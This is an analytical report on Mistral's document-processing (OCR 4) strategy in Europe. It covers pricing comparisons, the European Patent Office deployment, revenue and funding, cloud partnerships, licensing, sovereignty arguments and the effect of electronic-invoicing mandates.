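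"Equivalent accuracy" here also refers only to Rogo's measure of how well a system answered financial questions about documents full of charts and figures. Two systems can answer equally well even if one makes more transcription errors, as long as those errors are in text the questions don't depend on.

Rogo's handling of charts is puzzling, given OCR 4.1's near-zero chart score in LlamaIndex's test. Rogo may have switched on image annotations or passed the charts to another model. Either would cost extra, and a buyer with similar documents should ask whether the eightfold saving includes that cost.

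Anaqua reported that Mistral OCR was about four times as fast per page as its "incumbent provider". The Next Web described that provider as Anaqua's previous tool, but "incumbent" normally means the current supplier, so it's unclear from the quotation whether Anaqua had switched. The quotation doesn't include an accuracy figure or the other product's name.

Speed per page alone also doesn't determine how many pages a company can process in a day. If the old service takes eight seconds a page and Mistral takes two, 10,000 pages sent one after another take the old service about 22 hours and Mistral under six. A customer who can send four pages at once to the old service finishes just as quickly. The shorter wait is valuable when a person or another program needs each answer before continuing, but a furniture maker that processes its invoices overnight would gain nothing from it.

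## Judging Mistral's strategy for the European back office

At list price, a company that puts a million pages a month through Document AI pays Mistral $60,000 a year. Mistral is aiming for about $1 billion in annual revenue, and about 167 such customers would bring in 1% of that. Document AI is therefore a small business for Mistral unless its customers go on to buy something more expensive.

### Documents as a way in

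The Next Web interpreted the June launch this way. It described Mistral as Europe's AI champion going after the enterprise back office, and argued that a cheap, self-hostable document reader "pulls customers into the rest of its stack". In its own August announcement, Mistral mentions OCR only as one of its specialist models, alongside Voxtral for speech. The company makes a broader claim in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, where it calls itself the only company in the world that combines open-weight models, the computing capacity to run them and the products that use them.

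The products fit together. The furniture maker could start with Delcourt's invoices and later use Search Toolkit to search its old contracts, working from OCR 4's output. It could then use Studio, Mistral's service for building AI agents, to draft a complaint whenever a supplier overcharges. A larger company with unusual documents might pay for Forge, which trains custom models on a customer's data, and then reserve Mistral's GPUs to run them.

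Only a few customers would have to take that path. TIME (2026) put Mistral's annualised revenue at $400 million in early 2026 and its major enterprise clients at more than 100, so the average client paid at most about $4 million a year. Suppose 100 companies start with Document AI at $60,000 each, or $6 million in total. If two of them grow into average clients, they would bring in up to about $8 million.

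The strategy's weak point is that customers can easily take OCR output elsewhere. This makes OCR 4 easy to buy but a poor way to draw customers to Mistral's other products. OCR 4 returns Markdown and JSON, which any search or agent product can read, and Search Toolkit itself is free. A company that already uses Microsoft's search has no technical reason to replace it after adopting OCR 4.

In September, the menu on Mistral's website had an entry for "Document intelligence" and listed OCR 4 first among the latest models. By October, Mistral had reorganised the menu around sovereign AI, cloud services and industries, with no entry for documents. This is weak evidence that Mistral doesn't rely on document processing to attract customers, since it would probably have kept the link if it did.

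### The European Patent Office

The best-documented case of a customer starting with documents is the European Patent Office (EPO) in Munich, which did so before OCR 4. The EPO handles around 200,000 patent applications a year. Its examiners search earlier patents to decide whether an invention is new, and some of those patents exist only as old scans full of formulas, chemical structures and tables.

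The EPO and Mistral spent three months on a proof of concept. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter OCR model on more than 150,000 PDFs from 50,000 patents and built software that converts the model's Markdown into HTML and then into ST36, an XML format for patent documents. Mistral AI's *From PDFs to structured output* (2026) reports that the system can transcribe 400,000 pages a day, that it gets fewer than 1% of characters wrong, and that a job that used to take up to five days now takes a few minutes.

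All three figures come from Mistral. In March, the European Patent Office published *EPO partners with leading European AI startup to enhance patent process* (2026), which confirms that the office has integrated the system and reports "significantly higher extraction accuracy" but gives no numbers. Mistral also quotes the EPO's chief operating officer praising its OCR expertise.

On a page of 3,000 characters, an error rate just under 1% could mean almost 30 wrong characters, which is hard to reconcile with the "near-zero fault tolerance" that Mistral claims in the same article. Those errors would matter little in a keyword search but a great deal in a chemical formula. The third figure compares the slowest old jobs with typical new ones, so the average improvement is probably smaller.

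The figure of 400,000 pages a day is the system's capacity. At that rate it could process ten million pages in 25 days, while Mistral says the EPO processes "millions of pages" a year. Ten million pages would cost $40,000 at OCR 4's standard price. Mistral hasn't disclosed what the EPO pays, but a fee of that size would hardly cover a team of engineers for three months, so the valuable part of such a contract is the custom model and the work around it.

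The case supports half of The Next Web's theory. The EPO, a large public institution, did come to Mistral for help with paperwork, and it says it is evaluating "additional sovereign AI capabilities" for other work, although it hasn't announced that it will buy them from Mistral. But the EPO started with a custom project rather than working its way up from a cheap hosted service. Its results also come from a model trained on patents, so they don't show how OCR 4.1 would handle an insurer's claims.

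### Customers and revenue

Beyond the EPO, Mistral has named few customers for document work. Rogo and Anaqua endorsed OCR 4 at its launch. On its October home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, Mistral says BNP Paribas has cut customer identity checks from weeks to days. These checks involve a lot of paper, but Mistral doesn't specify which of its products the bank uses for them.

Mistral's better-known customers mostly bought its technology for work outside the back office. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, uses it to find faults in its equipment, and TotalEnergies uses it in oil and gas exploration. ASML and BNP Paribas are also Mistral shareholders, so even if both are satisfied, their business is weaker evidence of demand than that of customers with no stake.

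Mistral's total revenue has grown quickly. According to daily.dev's *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire*, a summary of a Forbes article, the company had revenue of $200 million in 2025. The Decoder reported that annualised revenue, which projects the current rate over a full year, had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. Mistral's target was $1 billion by the end of 2026.

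Deutscher (2026), in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*, gives a similar forecast of $80 million in monthly revenue by the end of the year. That is 2.4 times the early-2026 figure, which works out at about $33 million a month. By September, about two-thirds of the way through that period, Mistral's count of enterprise customers had risen only from "more than 100" to "125+". Both counts are loose, but they suggest that most of the growth would have to come from existing customers spending more or from much larger new contracts, rather than from many small OCR accounts.

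CFi.CN's *Mistral AI估值飙至231亿美元 收入暴增20倍* (2026) relays a LinkedIn post in which Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said the company earns most of its money by deploying models and agent platforms for businesses and helping them train custom models. Mistral hasn't published the share of revenue that comes from enterprise contracts. It also hasn't published its OCR revenue, the number of pages it processes or the number of OCR customers, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the OCR line makes a profit.

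Investors have been willing to pay for the growth anyway. In June, *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Mistral wanted to raise about €3 billion. On 8 September, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics. A year earlier, the company was worth €11.7 billion, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

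Mistral's new valuation of about $24 billion is 60 times its annualised revenue in early 2026 and 24 times its year-end target. Investors are betting on the whole business, so the valuation isn't evidence that document reading is succeeding. Mistral plans to spend the money mainly on research, computing capacity and international expansion.

### Selling through Microsoft and Amazon

Mistral sells independence from American technology, yet it distributes OCR 4 through two American clouds. In their July agreement, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) also said they would pursue enterprise customers together, pay for trial projects and offer credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft committed to using part of Mistral's new computing capacity in Europe.

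Mensch's defence of working with Microsoft is that it lets Mistral sell to companies and public institutions around the world through a platform they already trust with regulated work. In a joint interview with Reuters, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that combining American and European technology would give customers "continuous and assured access". Azure customers can also use Mistral's data centres in France, so some of the business goes to European machines.

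This is a good answer for a customer who mainly fears losing access, but not for one who wants no American company to be able to open its files, because that depends on who operates the service. Stanciuc points out that EU competition officials had already examined Microsoft's relationship with Mistral. Microsoft's decision not to take new shares may reassure them, but a hospital deciding where to send patient files needs to know who could open them.

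The partnership also creates a commercial problem for Mistral's plan to use document processing to sell its other products. A company that finds OCR 4 in Microsoft's catalogue already has a Microsoft account, and Microsoft sells its own search, agent tools, computing capacity and a competing document reader. The obvious next purchase is another Microsoft product. Joint selling may bring some of these customers back to Mistral, but OCR 4 could lead the rest to buy more from Microsoft.

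Amazon presents the same difficulty. Mistral says its models will remain available through partners, which is probably the right choice for a company with 125 large customers. Many European businesses will only buy software through a cloud they have already approved. Refusing to sell there would keep Mistral's sovereignty message consistent, but it would lose most of those buyers to Azure Document Intelligence and Textract.

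### Open weights, except for OCR

Customers lose the right to run OCR, one of Mistral's specialist models, when the licence ends. This conflicts with Mistral's October home page, which invites companies to start with its "frontier and specialist open-weight models" and promises, "We make the models. You keep them."

The September funding announcement contains an even bolder promise, that customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mensch, speaking about American suppliers, has warned companies to own their technology so that nobody can have them "turned off from one day to another". But Mistral gave users of OCR 4.0 one day's notice before retiring it, and the price of a page has quadrupled since the first version.

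Mistral's general reply is that customers can choose who runs the model: "We host it. Or you do." For OCR, self-hosting gives customers control over their documents and the timing of updates. But Mistral did not explain in either the August or the September announcement why OCR is an exception to its practice of releasing open weights.

Mistral probably withholds the weights from permissive release to protect its revenue. If it released them under a permissive licence, Amazon or any small hosting company could sell OCR 4 without paying Mistral, and the hospital with 200,000 pages a month would no longer need to buy a licence. Charging for a specialised model while giving away others is normal business practice, but it is harder to defend when the best free OCR models score about as well as OCR 4 on public benchmarks.

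### A Chinese model on European servers

Until August, Mistral hosted only its own models. It then began to host external ones, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first*. At first sight, hosting a Chinese model is an odd way to promote European independence.

Mistral replies that sovereignty includes choosing which model to use, and that GLM-5.2 runs on the same machines and under the same regional controls as its own models. The argument is sound on data protection, because downloaded weights can't transmit invoices to China, and Mistral controls the servers and the software around them. Buyers who still object to Chinese software can choose not to use GLM-5.2.

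Mistral's decision to host GLM-5.2 suggests that its own models don't cover everything customers want. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, also makes GLM-OCR, a free model. Mistral could host GLM-OCR on its EU endpoint at a lower price than OCR 4.1, which would be consistent with its argument about choice but would undercut its own product. It hasn't announced any plan to do so.

### Foreign shareholders and American chips

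Samsung, which led the September round, is South Korean. The other backers include Nvidia, Salesforce Ventures, BlackRock and several American venture capital firms, and Microsoft was already a shareholder. The European investors are ASML, BNP Paribas, the state of Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund, a roughly €5 billion vehicle that the European Commission set up so that large technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad. According to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), the French government also has an indirect stake.

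Mistral presents this mixture as an endorsement from three continents and stresses that industrial companies led its last two funding rounds, first ASML and then Samsung. Mensch has also called Europe the "natural place" for a stock market listing. A minority shareholder normally has no access to customers' documents, so the foreign investment makes little difference to the furniture maker.

Mistral's ownership could matter for the most sensitive public work, because SecNumCloud, the French security qualification, limits non-European shareholdings in a cloud provider. Mistral's announcement lists the investors but not the size of their stakes, so outsiders can't tell whether the company's own cloud would qualify. A ministry could avoid the question by running OCR 4 with a French host that already has the qualification.

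The dependence on hardware is harder to avoid. Gerut (2026), in *‘Getting control where we can’*, identifies chips as the one critical component of sovereign AI that Europe has to import. Mistral's expansion relies on Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. If the US restricted exports, chips already in France would keep working, but Mistral couldn't easily add more. Mensch responds that working with Microsoft helps close Europe's infrastructure gap. It does increase the computing power in Europe, but it doesn't change where the chips come from. OCR is less exposed than most of Mistral's products because a compact model needs so few chips.

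### Computing capacity and where customers run the models

Mistral's August programme sells sovereignty in three forms. Regional endpoints let customers choose where Mistral processes a request, but they lack some features that matter for OCR, such as batch mode. GLM-5.2 and later models from other developers give customers more models to choose from. In the third and most ambitious form, a group of companies commits to buying computing capacity for several years.

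Mistral converts these commitments into "European Compute Units", which customers can spend on any product that runs on Mistral Compute. Pooling demand is meant to make it possible to finance data centres that no single customer could support. The announcement includes supportive quotations from ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM, the travel technology company Amadeus and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts, but not the amount any of them has committed. Mistral plans to build up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030.

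Document processing will use almost none of the gigawatt Mistral is targeting. At the speed DeepSeek reports for its small OCR model, a server with eight older GPUs can process 1.6 million pages a day. If each server and its cooling draw ten kilowatts, a hundred servers would use one megawatt, a thousandth of Mistral's target. They could process 4.8 billion pages in a 30-day month, enough for 4,800 companies with a million pages a month each. To use a full gigawatt, Mistral needs customers who train models or run large numbers of agents.

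In the same announcement, Mistral said that most of its customers already run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. This supports the sovereignty pitch, since customers evidently value control. It's less helpful for selling computing capacity, because these customers have already arranged their own. Mistral therefore offers its capacity as an addition to what they manage themselves.

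The statement is also based on the number of customers, which doesn't measure pages or revenue. A bank that runs one chat model in its own data centre and sends its invoices to Mistral's hosted OCR service could count as a self-hosting customer. The majority also includes companies that run the models in Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud and so still use American infrastructure.

### How much demand does sovereignty create?

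Political events have helped Mistral more than any benchmark result has. In June the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for about two weeks, and Mensch said this validated his warnings. The EU buys more than 80% of its digital services from foreign providers, according to The Decoder, so Mistral has plenty of business to win.

The episode concerned models with advanced hacking abilities, and Washington seems unlikely to block invoice transcription. For OCR, the sovereignty argument rests on keeping documents confidential and being able to keep working through any kind of interruption. It is strongest for organisations such as banks, hospitals and ministries, whose demand also depends on procurement rules that politicians can change.

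Mistral is trying to influence those rules. In its European policy playbook, it calls on governments to "drive demand for homegrown AI". France elects a new president in April 2027, and Mensch told a conference in November that he expected support across the political spectrum. He may be right, but about 40% of Mistral's revenue already comes from customers outside Europe, who have less reason to care whether their supplier is European.

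### What electronic invoicing takes away

Mistral recommends OCR 4 for invoices, but European governments are abolishing the kind of invoice that has to be read with OCR. Legally, an electronic invoice is a structured file that already has separate fields for the supplier's name, the VAT and the total, so an ordinary PDF sent by email doesn't qualify.

| Rules | Date | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
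| Germany | 1 January 2025 | Businesses must be able to receive electronic invoices |
| Belgium | 1 January 2026 | Most businesses must use them for domestic sales to each other |
| France | 1 September 2026 | All businesses must be able to receive them; large and mid-sized ones must issue them |
| Germany | 1 January 2027 | Businesses with annual turnover above €800,000 must issue them |
| France | 1 September 2027 | Small businesses must issue them |
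| Germany | 1 January 2028 | Most remaining businesses must issue them |
| EU | 1 July 2030 | Businesses must use them for sales to businesses in other member states |

France had planned to start in July 2024 but postponed the launch. The current law allowed the government to delay the 2026 date by decree, but only until 1 December. The EU-wide requirement is part of a VAT reform member states adopted in March 2025, and countries with older domestic systems have until 2035 to align them.

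If Delcourt is a small company, it may still send the furniture maker a paper invoice in November 2026. From September 2027 its invoice will arrive as data, with 972.00 in the total field, so no stamp can cover the 7 and OCR 4 will have nothing to read. The furniture maker will still have to compare the price with the order, but neither a model nor a clerk will need to check the transcription.

Some electronic invoices look like ordinary PDFs. Factur-X in France and ZUGFeRD in Germany embed structured data in a PDF that people can read. A company that sends every incoming PDF to Document AI would pay to extract fields it already has, and might introduce errors. Its software should check for embedded data first.

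The French company described earlier processes a million pages a month, 200,000 of them invoices. If the reform turns four-fifths of those invoices into structured files, the company's standard bill at Mistral drops from $4,200 to $3,400. At Azure it drops further, from $4,050 to $2,450, because Azure charges twice as much for invoices. The reform therefore removes pages on which Mistral is cheaper, and Azure's lead grows from $150 to $950. Mistral would be cheaper overall only if the plain text can wait for batch mode, which would reduce its bill to $2,000.

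The European rules leave plenty of paperwork in place. They don't cover invoices from American or Chinese suppliers or most shop receipts, and Germany exempts invoices of up to €250. Drivers still bring back signed delivery notes, and an electronic invoice can have a scanned timesheet attached. Contracts, insurance claims, medical records, identity documents and letters from customers aren't invoices, so the rules don't apply to them. French companies must keep their accounting records for ten years, so the old scans won't disappear soon.

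These documents are harder to read than a clean printed invoice. Many contain handwriting, checkboxes or photographs, and OCR 4.1 is relatively weak at forms and handwriting. More of them will need a clerk, and clerks already cost much more than the model. The long-term market for OCR 4 in Europe therefore depends more on accuracy with difficult documents than on a low price for easy ones. That market also favours custom models like the EPO's, which would suit Mistral if enough customers can afford them.

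### Figures that would show the strategy working

Total revenue can't settle the matter, because Mistral could reach $1 billion by selling agents and computing capacity to companies that have never used OCR. The useful figures are more specific:

| Figure | Public information in December 2026 | Result that would support the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| OCR customers who later buy another Mistral product | None | A higher rate than among customers who started with something else |
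| Revenue from OCR and Document AI | None | Growth in pages as well as in price |
| Share of OCR sales made through Microsoft and Amazon | None | Cloud customers who go on to buy directly from Mistral |
| Pages other than invoices | None | Growth as electronic invoicing spreads |
| Renewals among self-hosting customers | None | Most customers renew although free models exist |
| Computing commitments from customers without shares | None | Signed contracts that cover a large part of the planned capacity |

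The first row is the most important and the easiest to misread. A large bank that buys OCR in March and agents in June may have planned to buy both from the start. Comparing OCR customers with similar companies that began with another product would come closer to showing whether starting with OCR led to the later purchases.

A stock market listing could make some of these numbers public, since a prospectus has to describe the business in detail. Mensch said in November that Mistral was preparing for a listing but wouldn't list this year. Until then, a buyer can ask the sales team for two reference customers who started with OCR, hold no Mistral shares and have since bought something else from Mistral.
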